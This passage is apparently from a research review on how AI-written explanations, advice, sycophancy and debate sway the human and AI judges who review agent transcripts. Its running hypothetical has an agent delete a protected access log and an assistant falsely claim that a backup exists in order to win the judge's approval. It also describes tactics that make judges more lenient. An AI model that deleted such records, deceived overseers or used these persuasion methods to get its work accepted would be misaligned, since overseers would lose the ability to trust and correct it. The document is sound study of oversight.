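An assistant can persuade a judge to accept the migration even after the judge has learned about the deleted log. Suppose it reports the deletion but recommends "acceptable", falsely claiming that the backup server holds an identical copy of the file. The recommendation would be right if the copy existed, so the judge can't find the mistake by thinking harder about the argument, and someone has to check the server. In Vasconcelos and colleagues' maze experiments, explanations helped people catch wrong answers because checking an explanation took much less work than solving a hard maze. Several other experiments have measured how explanations that are harder to check affect people's decisions.

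### Wrong labels and wrong reasons

Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) compared the effect of a wrong label alone with that of a wrong label plus an explanation in *Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing Than Honest AI*. Their 1,192 participants each rated 20 statements from 1 ("definitely false") to 5 ("definitely true"), saw feedback from an AI system, and could then revise the rating. About half rated news headlines and the rest rated trivia. Some saw only a label, such as "This is FALSE", while others also saw an explanation. About half the feedback was deliberately wrong.

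| Effect of wrong feedback on belief, in points | Label alone | Added by the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| False headlines | +0.71 | +0.32 |
| True headlines | −1.72 | −0.72 |
| False trivia | +1.19 | +0.01 (not significant) |
| True trivia | −2.57 | −0.28 (not significant) |

Wrong feedback with an explanation lowered belief in true headlines by 2.44 points on a scale that spans only four. Most of this drop came from the label, as did nearly all of the effect on trivia. Danry and colleagues suggest that people care less about trivia and so don't need a reason to change their minds. The version published a year later, *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025), concentrates on the 589 people who rated headlines, where explanations did make a difference.

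Deceptive explanations also changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, by an extra 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. Danry and colleagues suspect this is because false explanations are more novel or emotional. A simpler reason may be that someone who already rates a true headline 4 can go up by only one point after an honest explanation, but down by three after a deceptive one. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that falsehoods are more convincing in themselves.

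### Why reflection did not protect people

Participants also took a three-puzzle test of *cognitive reflection*, the ability to resist the first answer that comes to mind. The puzzles were of the kind Shaw and Nave used. People who did well were not significantly better at resisting wrong feedback, whether or not it came with an explanation.

Someone who stops to think can find the error in a puzzle because the puzzle contains everything needed to solve it, but judging a headline requires facts that the headline doesn't contain. One deceptive explanation said that President Biden had visited troops only in Germany, never in Poland, and reflection alone couldn't reveal that the Poland visit took place. Danry and colleagues also suggest that people may defer to a system that looks like a fact-checker. Three puzzles are a coarse measure, though, and the 2025 paper describes this result as exploratory.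 Confidence in their own knowledge didn't protect people either, since those who said they knew more about a false headline believed it slightly more after a deceptive explanation.

Faulty logic did make the explanations less convincing, at least for false headlines. Danry and colleagues call an explanation *logically valid* if the label would have to be correct, supposing the explanation were true. The one about troops in Poland is valid, because if Biden had never been there, the headline would be false. In an invalid one, the reason given for believing a headline about an event called "Abort-a-Palooza" was that Planned Parenthood had announced a bus tour with a different name. Even if the tour were real, it wouldn't make the headline true. For false headlines, invalid explanations were an estimated 0.35 points less persuasive than valid ones. The difference was not significant for true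 headlines or for trivia.

Training in logic would therefore help a judge catch only some wrong explanations. If the assistant argued that the deletion was fine because every test passed, the judge could object that the tests don't check for deleted files. But the training would not expose the argument about the backup copy, because that argument is logically valid.

These explanations were some of the best that GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, could write. The researchers had it generate five honest and five deceptive explanations for each of 40 headlines, ranked them automatically for relevance and lack of repetition, checked the top ones by hand, and kept one of each kind for 28 headlines. An unfiltered assistant would also produce some that were easy to dismiss, but current models write far better than GPT-3. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*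 (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports on 3,996 Americans who discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI model. The researchers told the model to argue for or against the theory and allowed it to lie. Across several leading models, arguing against the theory was not consistently more persuasive than arguing for it. Very large changes in belief were more common when the model argued against the theory, and a later correction could undo the effect of arguing for it.

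### Explanations and agreement

By 2020, a number of studies had found that people made better decisions when an AI system explained its recommendations. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noticed that in the studies they reviewed, the AI system alone would have done better than the person with its help. Anything that made people agree with the AI more often would therefore have raised their scores, even if they learned nothing from the explanations.

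Bansal and colleagues chose tasks on which people and the AI system were about equally accurate. Their 1,626 participants decided whether beer and book reviews were positive or negative, or answered logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, a law school entrance exam. Some worked alone, while others saw the system's recommendation and confidence, in some cases with an explanation. The explanation was a set of highlighted words for reviews and a short argument based on an exam preparation book for the LSAT. One of the researchers wrote arguments for the wrong options in the same style to make them plausible.

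On beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI system 84%. People who saw its recommendation and confidence reached 89%, and those who also saw the main type of explanation reached 88%. Explanations didn't significantly improve accuracy on the other tasks either. On beer reviews and the LSAT, they raised accuracy when the system was right and lowered it when the system was wrong, and the two effects roughly canceled out.

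Book reviews were an exception, where explaining the recommendation raised accuracy by about 5% on the reviews that the system got wrong. People found most of these mistakes easy to spot, and Bansal and colleagues suspect that participants noticed them and learned to rely on the system less.

In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) ran a similar test with ChatGPT (GPT-3.5). They asked 80 people to decide whether claims were true. Other people had written the claims to be hard to check. One group saw ten relevant passages from Wikipedia, and another saw ChatGPT's verdict and explanation, based on the same passages. ChatGPT judged 78% of the claims correctly.

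| Share of claims judged correctly | ChatGPT right | ChatGPT wrong | Minutes per claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 61% | 49% | not given |
| Passages | 79% | 54% | 2.5 |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% | 1.0 |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% | 2.7 |
| Arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% | not given |

Overall, people were almost equally accurate with explanations (74%) and passages (73%), and much more accurate with either than without help (59%). Explanations also cut the time by more than half. But when ChatGPT was wrong, people who saw its explanation were less accurate than people without help.

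Showing people the passages as well did not clearly solve this. People who saw both took as long as people who had only the passages, so they probably read them, but they were right about only 43% of the claims that ChatGPT got wrong. Each group had just 16 people, so the gap between 43% and 54% could be chance. Still, a company can't assume that placing the relevant steps next to the assistant's argument will cancel out its effect.

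Si and colleagues also asked people how they had reached their decisions. When people who saw only the explanation caught a mistake by ChatGPT, the most common reason (41%) was that it had contradicted itself. In one case, it called a claim false and then listed facts that showed the claim was true. A more capable assistant would contradict itself less often, so its remaining mistakes would be harder to notice.

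### More lenient or more discerning?

An explanation that makes a judge accept more transcripts might help the judge recognize acceptable behavior, or it might lower the standard that all behavior has to meet. Psychologists separate these two effects with *signal detection theory*, which assumes that each transcript gives the judge an impression of how acceptable the behavior was, and that the judge accepts the transcript if this impression is strong enough. Acceptable transcripts give stronger impressions on average, but some unacceptable ones give stronger impressions than some acceptable ones.

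*Sensitivity*, written d′, is the distance between the averages of the two groups, and measures how well the judge can tell them apart. The *criterion*, written c, is the point at which an impression becomes strong enough to accept. It is 0 when it lies midway between the two averages, and negative when the judge is more lenient than that. Both come from the judge's acceptance rates:

d′ = z(share of acceptable cases accepted) − z(share of unacceptable cases accepted)

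c = −½ × [z(share of acceptable cases accepted) + z(share of unacceptable cases accepted)]

Here z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so z(50%) = 0, z(80%) = 0.84 and z(30%) = −0.52.

Suppose a judge working alone accepts 80% of acceptable transcripts and 30% of unacceptable ones. With an assistant's explanations, the same judge accepts 92% and 50%.

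| | Alone | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable cases accepted | 80% | 92% |
| Unacceptable cases accepted | 30% | 50% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.37 | 1.41 |
| Criterion (c) | −0.16 | −0.70 |

The explanations made this judge more lenient but barely better at telling acceptable transcripts from unacceptable ones. If the judge had seen no explanations and had relaxed the standard enough to pass half of the unacceptable transcripts, 91% of the acceptable ones would have passed too.

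Accuracy can rise even when the judge accepts more bad transcripts. If 800 of 1,000 transcripts are acceptable, the judge alone wrongly rejects 160 and wrongly accepts 60, for an accuracy of 78%. With explanations, the judge wrongly rejects 64 and wrongly accepts 100, and accuracy rises to almost 84%. A company that tracked only accuracy would conclude that the explanations had helped, even though the number of bad transcripts accepted into the training data had risen by two-thirds.

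Leniency is easier to correct than poor discernment. If this judge kept using the explanations but became strict enough to accept only 30% of unacceptable transcripts again, 81% of acceptable ones would still pass, about as many as before. But the company would need transcripts whose correct verdicts it already knew to work out how much stricter the judge should be.

### Newer studies with people

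*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes the research on explanations and reliance as conflicting, and the most recent experimental results aren't fully consistent either.

One of them, *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026), fits the older pattern. In it, 320 people predicted whether someone's income was above a threshold or whether a student had passed a course. Everyone saw a prediction by GPT-4o, and most also saw an explanation, which was neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive. People with explanations followed the predictions more often, whether they were right or wrong, and their accuracy did not change significantly. The researchers had expected persuasive wording to lower accuracy, but it didn't. An exploratory analysis suggested that the more persuasive explanations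 made people slower and worse at telling right predictions from wrong ones.

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) asked high school graduates to judge an AI model's answers to questions from a very difficult engineering entrance exam, which the participants could not easily check. Half of the answers were wrong, and participants earned 25 cents for each correct judgment. Some saw only the answer. Others also saw the model's reasoning trace (the long text it produces before it answers), a summary of that trace, an argument that the answer was right, or arguments on both sides. The sensitivity and criterion below follow from the acceptance rates the paper reports.

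| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 | −0.18 |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 | −0.42 |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 | −0.39 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.39 | −0.22 |
| Arguments on both sides | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 | −0.19 |

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided arguments persuade without informing, and that only arguments on both sides help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their figures support part of this. The one-sided argument and the trace did make people more lenient, while arguments on both sides did not. But sensitivity, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, was higher with every kind of explanation than with none, and highest with the trace. With only 25 people per group and about 100 judgments behind each percentage,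 even a ten-point difference could be chance, so the study can't show which kind of explanation informs people best.

People in this study rated the one-sided argument the most helpful, and Palod and colleagues suspect that training on human approval has made models good at writing such arguments. When people found a reasoning trace helpful, they accepted the answer 87% of the time, and 44% of the answers they accepted were wrong. A company that chose an assistant's explanation style by asking its judges which they liked could end up with the one that misled them most.

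*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found that explanations clearly helped people answer LSAT questions. People who saw only the AI system's prediction were right 48.5% of the time, while those who also saw a language model's explanation were right 72.5% of the time. When the system was wrong, the group with explanations answered correctly more often than any other group, but still less than half the time. Part of the reason may be that an LSAT question, like a maze, contains what a person needs to check an argument about it. That can't be the whole reason, because Bansal and colleagues also used LSAT questions and found that explanations made people less accurate when the system was wrong. In their study, a researcher wrote the misleading arguments to be plausible, and a language model that has made a mistake may defend it less convincingly.

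### AI judges that became more lenient

Developers also use AI models as judges, as He and colleagues did in their second experiment, so it matters whether explanations sway these models too. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models that can process both images and text. Each model was given a question about a picture, such as a medical scan or chart, and judged whether an answer to it was correct. The researchers kept the picture, question and answer the same and changed only the explanation.

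Without an explanation, the AI judges rejected 42.4% of wrong answers. They rejected 29.7% with a plain justification and 28.6% with step-by-step reasoning. They also rejected fewer right answers, 12.6% with a plain justification compared with 23.3% without an explanation. On average, their criterion moved toward acceptance by about 0.4, with no clear change in sensitivity. This is the same pattern as in the invented example. Overall accuracy fell by less than two points, so the pattern was again hard to see from accuracy alone.

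The researchers wrote further explanations using 41 persuasion techniques, including threats, and these had about the same average effect as plain justifications. Similarly, in Sabour and colleagues' trial with people, an AI with a hidden aim was only slightly more effective when it also had a catalog of manipulative tactics.

An explanation had to fit the case to persuade the AI judges. Generic filler moved them slightly toward rejection, and an explanation written for a different question moved all 14 strongly in that direction. Plausible explanations didn't persuade every model, and two of them, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers when they saw one.

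### AI judges that became stricter

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, found a shift in the opposite direction. They had five AI models check restaurant recommendations against a customer's requirements, such as a low price and good service. Each model saw the options, some customer reviews and the recommendation, which either met every requirement or broke exactly one. When it broke one, a review always exposed the fault. For example, one customer wanted something cheap, and a review complained of an $80 meal.

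The researchers presented the assistant's recommendations with no account of how it had reached them, with a four-step summary, or with an account that went through the requirements one by one. The most elaborate account also claimed that the assistant had rechecked a particular requirement, which was false whenever the recommendation broke that requirement. These accounts did not hide the faults from the AI judges, which rejected over 99% of faulty recommendations without an account and 100% with the most elaborate one.

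Instead, they rejected more of the good recommendations, from 39% with no account to 60% with the most elaborate one. On the scale used above, the criterion rose from 0.94 to 1.58, while sensitivity stayed between about 2.3 and 2.7. Qwen3-Next-80B went from rejecting 58% of good recommendations to 96%, and it was almost exactly as confident in these mistakes as in its correct acceptances. Two Anthropic models changed much less.

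Wrong rejections happened partly because the reviews did not show which restaurant they described. The AI judges gave this reason for about 60% of the wrong rejections. When the researchers labeled the reviews by restaurant, the judges stopped giving that reason and wrong rejections fell sharply. But for three of the five models, wrong rejections still rose as the accounts became more detailed, often because the model counted a requirement as failed when no review had confirmed it.

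### What could reconcile the two results

The choice of models can't fully explain the difference, because both studies tested Google's Gemma 3 27B and got opposite results. In Cai and colleagues' tests, explanations cut the share of right answers the model rejected from 33% to between 10% and 18%. In Chen and colleagues' tests with unlabeled reviews, the most elaborate account raised that share from 37% to 58%.

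The explanations themselves differed. Cai and colleagues used reasons why an answer was right, while Chen and colleagues used claims that someone had checked it. A reason that seems to match the evidence may supply something an AI judge can't work out for itself. A claim that someone checked the answer gives the judge one more statement to confirm, and possibly one more reason to reject the answer if it can't.

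The evidence was also easier to use in the restaurant task, where the decisive fact was stated in plain text. In the picture task, the AI judges answered only 52% of the questions correctly on average on their own, so an explanation could sway them more easily. But difficulty doesn't explain the whole effect. On a separate set of easy questions, which the judges answered with 93% accuracy, persuasive explanations still reduced the share of wrong answers they rejected from 84% to 77%.

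Instructions probably mattered as well. Chen and colleagues told the models that the assistant was sometimes wrong and asked them to verify its claims before deciding. When Cai and colleagues told their models to judge conservatively, rejections of wrong answers rose by about a quarter on average, although a few models barely changed.

The migration partly resembles both tasks. Its fault is a plain contradiction between two pieces of text, as in the restaurant task, but the two are 172 steps apart in a long transcript. Chen and colleagues say their study leaves open whether a detailed account could hide an error when the evidence is not in plain view.

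Neither study used people as judges, and there are reasons to expect people to differ. An AI judge takes in all of a long explanation every time, whereas a person may skim or skip it. In most of the human experiments above, as in Cai and colleagues' study, explanations made people more willing to accept an answer. Danry and colleagues' data contain a faint sign of the opposite effect. When a deceptive explanation argued against a true headline, each additional word made it slightly less convincing, by about 0.03 points. They found no such effect for false headlines, and in Hackenburg and colleagues' political conversations, the AI models that made more claims persuaded people more.

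## Are judgments of right and wrong moved as easily as judgments of fact?

The misleading explanations in those experiments were mostly about facts, such as whether a headline was true. Someone judging an agent's behavior has to establish what the agent did and with what effect, but also has to decide, by some standard, whether that is permissible. In the billing migration, the judge has to determine as a matter of fact whether the agent deleted the access log after opening the administrator's note, and then decide whether a nearly full disk excuses the deletion.

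An assistant can influence both judgments of fact and judgments of right and wrong. Suppose an agent deletes a log to keep a billing service running. If the assistant falsely claims that a backup server holds a copy of the log, the judge applies a sound standard to the wrong facts. If it argues that the agent's first duty is to keep the service running, the judge may know every relevant fact and still accept the deletion. Checking the server can correct only the first mistake. The second can also affect later judgments, because a judge who comes to believe that emergencies excuse deletion will probably accept it the next time an agent deletes a record under pressure.

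### How cleanly the two questions separate

Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, tested whether people establish the facts and apply the standard as separate steps. They invented four simple rules, including a dress code and a school meal policy, and each rule banned three features. One group saw the rule and decided whether a picture or comment broke it. Another group never saw the rule and only reported which features were present, and the researchers then applied the rule to those reports. For each rule, each group judged 2,000 items, with 20 judgments per item.

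The second method found more violations under all four rules. The gap was 15 to 20 percentage points for meals and for dogs in apartments, and less than 8 points for clothing and online comments. People who knew they were judging whether a rule had been broken also reported fewer of the banned features. Telling the second group what the judgments were for did not close the gap.

So if a company asked its judges only factual questions ("Did the agent delete a file? Had it read a note about that file?") and then applied a rule to their answers, it would probably reject more transcripts than the same judges would if they ruled directly. The result also suggests that an assistant could change which facts a judge reports by making the judge's standard more lenient.

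### Advice on moral dilemmas

For *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (2023), Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl repeatedly asked ChatGPT in December 2022 whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. Some of its answers supported the sacrifice and others opposed it. Each participant then read one of these answers and judged one of two dilemmas. In the *switch* dilemma, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. In the *bridge* dilemma, the way to stop the trolley is to push a stranger off a bridge into its path.

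The advice shifted judgments in both dilemmas, and in the bridge dilemma it reversed the majority view. It had nearly the same effect whether people thought it came from ChatGPT or from a "moral advisor". Afterward, 80% said they would have made the same judgment without the advice. But the judgments they imagined making alone also depended on which advice they had read, in most cases about as strongly as their actual judgments did. Only 67% thought the other participants would have judged the same way without advice.

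*ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2025), a follow-up with 1,269 people, repeated the bridge dilemma and removed the argument from half of the answers, leaving only a recommendation.

| Share who said pushing the stranger was right | Advice to push | Advice not to push |
|---|---|---|
| First study, ChatGPT | 63% | 25% |
| First study, "moral advisor" | 72% | 17% |
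| Follow-up, ChatGPT with argument | 70% | 27% |
| Follow-up, ChatGPT without argument | 77% | 23% |
| Follow-up, "moral advisor" with argument | 75% | 18% |
| Follow-up, "moral advisor" without argument | 78% | 19% |

Advice swayed people as much without an argument as with one. Krügel and colleagues suggest that moral dilemmas are so uncomfortable that people welcome any advice as an easy way out. The arguments may still have made people more comfortable with the advice. People who followed ChatGPT rated its advice 4.31 out of 6 for plausibility when it came with an argument and 3.49 when it didn't.

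These figures probably overstate the effect. Both studies analyzed only people who could correctly say afterward who had advised them and what the advice was (767 of 1,851 people in the first study). Those who forgot the advice may well have been less affected by it. Neither study had a group that received no advice.

Ikeda (2024), in *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas*, included a group in Japan that received no advice. Of these 111 people, 50.5% approved of diverting the trolley (the switch dilemma) and 22.5% approved of pushing the stranger (the bridge dilemma). Another 1,814 people received advice on one of four problems. The advice shifted judgments in the switch dilemma but had no significant effect in the bridge dilemma, where Krügel and colleagues had found a large effect. Ikeda suggests that strong negative feelings about an act make people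 resist advice to approve of it. But *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026), which had a language model argue against people's own judgments, found no significant difference between the two dilemmas in how many people reversed their judgments. It is therefore hard to predict which moral judgments an assistant could change.

Conversation may have a more lasting effect than a single answer. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), 53 people discussed four moral scenarios with a chatbot instructed to make their judgments stricter or more lenient, and four with a chatbot that had no such instructions. The first chatbot shifted judgments in the intended direction by 0.7 to 1.6 standard deviations, and two weeks later the shift had grown to between 1.0 and 2.1. The second chatbot had no effect. People did not notice the attempt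 to persuade them, and found the two chatbots equally likable and convincing. However, their views on how much punishment an act deserved did not shift, so a judge might come to see a deletion as less wrong without changing their mind about what the consequences should be. The size of the effect is uncertain because the study had so few participants.

### Moral and factual questions compared

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* provides the most direct comparison. In its experiment, 1,500 people each made ten of 30 kinds of decision, such as forecasting the stock market or sharing money with a stranger. They first said which way they were leaning, then decided either alone or after discussing the decision with a chatbot. On average, the conversation brought people with opposite leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together. This effect did not differ significantly between moral and non-moral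 decisions, or between decisions with and without a right answer. However, the chatbot wasn't pushing for a particular choice, so the experiment tested ordinary advice rather than steering.

The studies of steering allow only a rough comparison. In Liu and colleagues' quiz, accuracy was 27 points higher when Claude argued for the right answer than when it argued for the wrong one. In the bridge dilemma, the gap between people who received opposite advice from ChatGPT was 38 points in the first study and 43 in the follow-up, when the advice came with an argument. But the quiz takers earned money for being right, and the quiz results include people who forgot what Claude had told them. Going by Ikeda's results for the bridge dilemma, advice would move moral judgments much less than it moved quiz answers.

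People can also defer to an AI on a question they could answer by looking. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2025) asked people whether a set of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, then showed them a biased AI system's answer. When the AI disagreed with them, they changed their answer about 33% of the time. None of this suggests that moral judgments are generally harder to move than factual ones.

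### Being told that one is right

An assistant can also influence people by agreeing with them. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) gave 11 AI models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had decided that all of these posters were in the wrong, but on average the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases.

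They then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants, published in *Science* in 2026, to test how such replies affect people. In two of the experiments, people imagined themselves in a conflict taken from the forum and read a reply that either affirmed or disapproved of what they had done. In the other, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with an affirming or a disapproving model. On a seven-point scale, those who received affirmation rated themselves 1.0 to 2.0 points more in the right and were 0.5 to 1.5 points less willing to repair the relationship. The effects were smallest in the discussions of real conflicts. When participants wrote to the other person, 50% of those who had received affirmation apologized or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the rest.

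Some of this may be a change in which facts people considered rather than in their standards. The affirming replies were less likely to mention the other person or that person's point of view, so they presented the evidence selectively.

The experiments had no neutral condition, because people tended to take "neutral" replies as approval. Part of the difference may therefore come from disapproving replies making people more self-critical than they would have been alone. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* supports this reading, since it found no significant shift toward people's initial leaning, compared with deciding without the chatbot, even when the researchers instructed the chatbot to be more sycophantic than usual. A judge reviewing a stranger's agent also has less to defend than someone recalling a quarrel. But a judge who built the agent, or who has already accepted ten similar transcripts,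 may be glad to hear that the next one is acceptable.

### Suggested words and suggested labels

A company may ask its judges to write down the reasons for each verdict, and an assistant could easily draft them. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) studied how such help affects opinions. They asked 1,506 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, while others saw suggestions from GPT-3, which had hidden instructions to argue for one side.

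People with a slanted assistant were about twice as likely to argue for its side in their posts, although on average they wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any of its words. Their own opinions moved less. In a later survey, 45% of those whose assistant favored social media said it was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. Only 10% of people who already agreed with the assistant noticed that its suggestions were unbalanced, compared with 30% of those who disagreed.

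The posts leaned toward the assistant's view from the first sentence. If its arguments had persuaded people gradually, the effect would have grown over the course of the post. Jakesch and colleagues suggest that people may partly infer what they think from what they have just written. If so, a judge who accepts a drafted sentence such as "The agent acted reasonably under pressure" might come to believe it.

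Suggestions can also make people agree with each other. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025), 410 people labeled quotes from community conversations by theme, a task on which unaided people showed only low to medium agreement. Five people labeled each quote, and a theme was confirmed if at least three chose it. On the main set of quotes, about health and vaccination, people working without suggestions confirmed 40% of the themes that GPT-4 would have suggested. When people could see the suggestions, they confirmed 81% to 87%. The share that all five people chose rose from 8% to 38% when the software highlighted the suggestions in advance.

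The assisted labels also gave a different picture of the community. People working alone applied the theme "basing decisions on data" to four quotes, while people who saw suggestions applied it to 19. People with suggestions were more confident but no faster. If developers had graded GPT-4 against the assisted labels, its average score would have risen from 0.47 to 0.79, where 1 is perfect, without any change in the model. A company whose judges all use the same assistant could similarly mistake the assistant's influence for independent agreement among the judges.

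### Corrupted or improved?

The main difficulty in measuring influence on questions of standards is that the unaided labels weren't necessarily better. Suppose 30 of 100 judges would accept the migration on their own, and 60 accept it after consulting an assistant. The counts would be the same whether the assistant corrupted 30 verdicts by inventing a backup copy or found a company policy that puts running services ahead of old logs, in which case it may have corrected them.

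*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* also could measure accuracy only in tasks with a right answer, where the chatbot raised it by 0.12 standard deviations. In the other tasks, it could measure only how confident people were that they had made the best decision for themselves, which rose by a similar amount. That rise may not mean their decisions improved, because Shaw and Nave's participants also became more confident when they had a chatbot that was wrong about half the time.

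*Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) argues that a lasting shift in moral judgment is better evidence of real persuasion than a brief one, which may only mean that people went along with the advice outwardly. But a judge can sincerely adopt a worse standard, so waiting to see whether a change lasts doesn't show whether it was for the better.

Giving people opposite advice is a partial test of how easily an assistant can move their moral judgments. In the first trolley study, 63% of people approved of pushing the stranger after ChatGPT argued for it, and 25% approved after it argued against. If the two groups were otherwise alike, at least 38% of people would have followed whichever advice they received. A company could run a similar test by giving comparable groups of judges two versions of an assistant that favor opposite verdicts. The difference between the groups' verdicts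 would measure how far the assistant can steer judges, but it wouldn't show which version steers them toward the better verdict.

### What to measure a verdict against

A company needs a standard to tell whether a verdict has become worse. It could use a written rule, such as "never delete a file that someone has told you to keep." An assistant can't change a rule written beforehand, but it can influence how a judge applies it. Reasonable people also apply rules differently. Among items whose features people disagreed about, Balagopalan and colleagues found that their two ways of applying the same rule gave significantly different results for up to 63%. A rule can also be wrong for a case that the company did not foresee. If deleting the log had been the only way to stop the server from corrupting every customer's account, the company might have wanted the agent to delete it.

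Another candidate is the majority verdict of several judges who work without an assistant. This protects the comparison from the assistant's influence, but unaided judges often miss the facts, and voting can make that worse. If each of five judges independently has a 40% chance of spotting the deletion, a majority will spot it only 32% of the time. The company could give the panel a statement of the facts and ask only whether the conduct was permissible, but whoever writes the statement has to choose what to include and how to word it. A panel's verdict also reflects its members' norms, a limitation Cheng and colleagues acknowledge about their Reddit forum. And if the assistant raises a good point that nobody on the panel thought of, the improved verdict will count as an error.

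The company could instead ask what the judge still endorses after hearing the opposing case. This allows the judge to learn something, since a verdict based on a good reason should survive a good reply. But by then the assistant has already influenced the judge, and the trolley studies suggest that people quickly come to regard advice as their own view. The outcome also depends on the quality of the reply, because a weak one would leave a bad verdict in place and a misleading one could overturn a good verdict.

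Even so, under this standard, being moved by a good reason is not manipulation, whether the reason concerns a fact or a value. A judge who thought the access log was mere paperwork should become stricter on realizing that it protects customers from snooping employees. If the company treated every departure from the unaided verdict as damage, it would also reject this kind of improvement.

The trolley study shows that a recommendation can change people's moral judgments even without a reason. One way to check whether a reason decided a judge's verdict is to apply it to a case where it favors the opposite verdict. A judge who accepts the deletion because an outage is worse than a lost record should also reject an agent's decision to let the billing service crash to save a log. If the judge accepts both, the stated reason probably did not decide the first verdict.

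## Does hearing the case for both sides protect the judge?

A second assistant can argue the opposing case to the judge. Suppose one AI advocate argues that the billing migration was acceptable, reporting that the service works and every test passed. A second argues that it was unacceptable, and earns its reward only if the judge agrees. The second advocate therefore has a strong incentive to show the judge the administrator's note and the delete command, which the first left out.

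In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training AI systems by having two advocates argue before a human judge. Both advocates see the same question, and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, and the judge decides which of them gave the most useful true information. The debate is zero-sum. Researchers often compare debate with consultancy, in which a single advocate, the consultant, usually has to argue for the wrong answer half the time.

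### What an opponent adds

Irving and colleagues tried the idea on a very simple case of selective evidence. Two AI players saw a picture of a handwritten digit, but the judge, an image classifier, did not. One player named the right digit and the other a wrong one, and they took turns revealing single pixels. Neither could lie about a pixel, but each could choose which ones to show. From six randomly chosen pixels, the judge identified 59.4% of the digits. When the players chose the pixels, the honest one won 88.9% of the time. This fell to 74.4% when the liar didn't have to name its digit in advance.

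The liar's wins came mostly from a few digits. A 5 was particularly easy to pass off as an 8, probably because the players could reveal only pixels that belonged to the digit. The honest player couldn't show the judge an empty space where an 8 would have had a line. An advocate who disputes an agent's conduct may also need to show that something is missing. If the other side claims that the backup server holds a copy of the log, a listing of the backup folder would settle the question, but quoting the agent's steps would not.

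In disclosure theory, the judge has to infer what a silent assistant is hiding, but an opponent who has seen the same record can show it to the judge.

Debate could also save the judge a lot of reading. Suppose the advocates disagree about which files the server held after step 340. One states which files it held after step 170, and the other says whether the mistake comes before or after that point. They keep halving the range of steps in dispute, and after at most nine rounds they disagree about a single step, which the judge can check.

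In Irving and colleagues' analysis, a judge who can do only a modest amount of checking could settle any problem in the complexity class PSPACE if both sides argued perfectly. PSPACE contains the problems a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. With a single advocate, the same judge could settle only problems in NP, whose solutions are quick to verify once found.

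### What the argument assumes

The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues think should be tested in each setting. The judge must also be able to follow the debate and willing to change their mind. People often rate an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion, and an advocate might learn to exploit that.

The rules may also feel unnatural to the judge. An advocate wins by refuting any one of the opponent's points, which keeps debates short. But a judge who learns that the backup copy doesn't exist may still accept the deletion because the argument about an outage was so vivid. Verdicts that rest on many weak pieces of evidence are even harder to debate this way, because refuting one piece proves little. Irving and colleagues suggest that advocates state how confident they are in each point, so that an opponent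 can attack a point only for being overconfident.

In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested whether style can sway a debate's judge. Each of 369 participants read one AI-written debate about a detective story they had not read, then named the culprit. One side accused the real culprit and the other an innocent suspect, and both had instructions to stick to the facts. In most of the debates, the researchers rewrote one side's speeches to use jargon, logical fallacies, extra length or an anchor (an early claim meant to influence how people judge what follows). On average, this moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points toward the rewritten side, whether or not that side was right. None of the four tactics had a significant effect by itself.

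An opponent's response is supposed to protect the judge in a debate, but the experiment did not let opponents respond to the manipulated speeches. The researchers left the other side's speeches as they were before the rewriting, so no opponent pointed out a fallacy or complained about the padding. They also kept only rewrites that had swayed at least one of six AI judges. A warning from the opponent might have helped, because the only people who correctly identified the manipulated side, 30% of the total, chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else.

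Participants were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% of the time when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to speaking order. But they used only four stories and never changed the order within a story, so two of the stories may have been harder. Whichever explanation is right, participants did little better than guessing overall.

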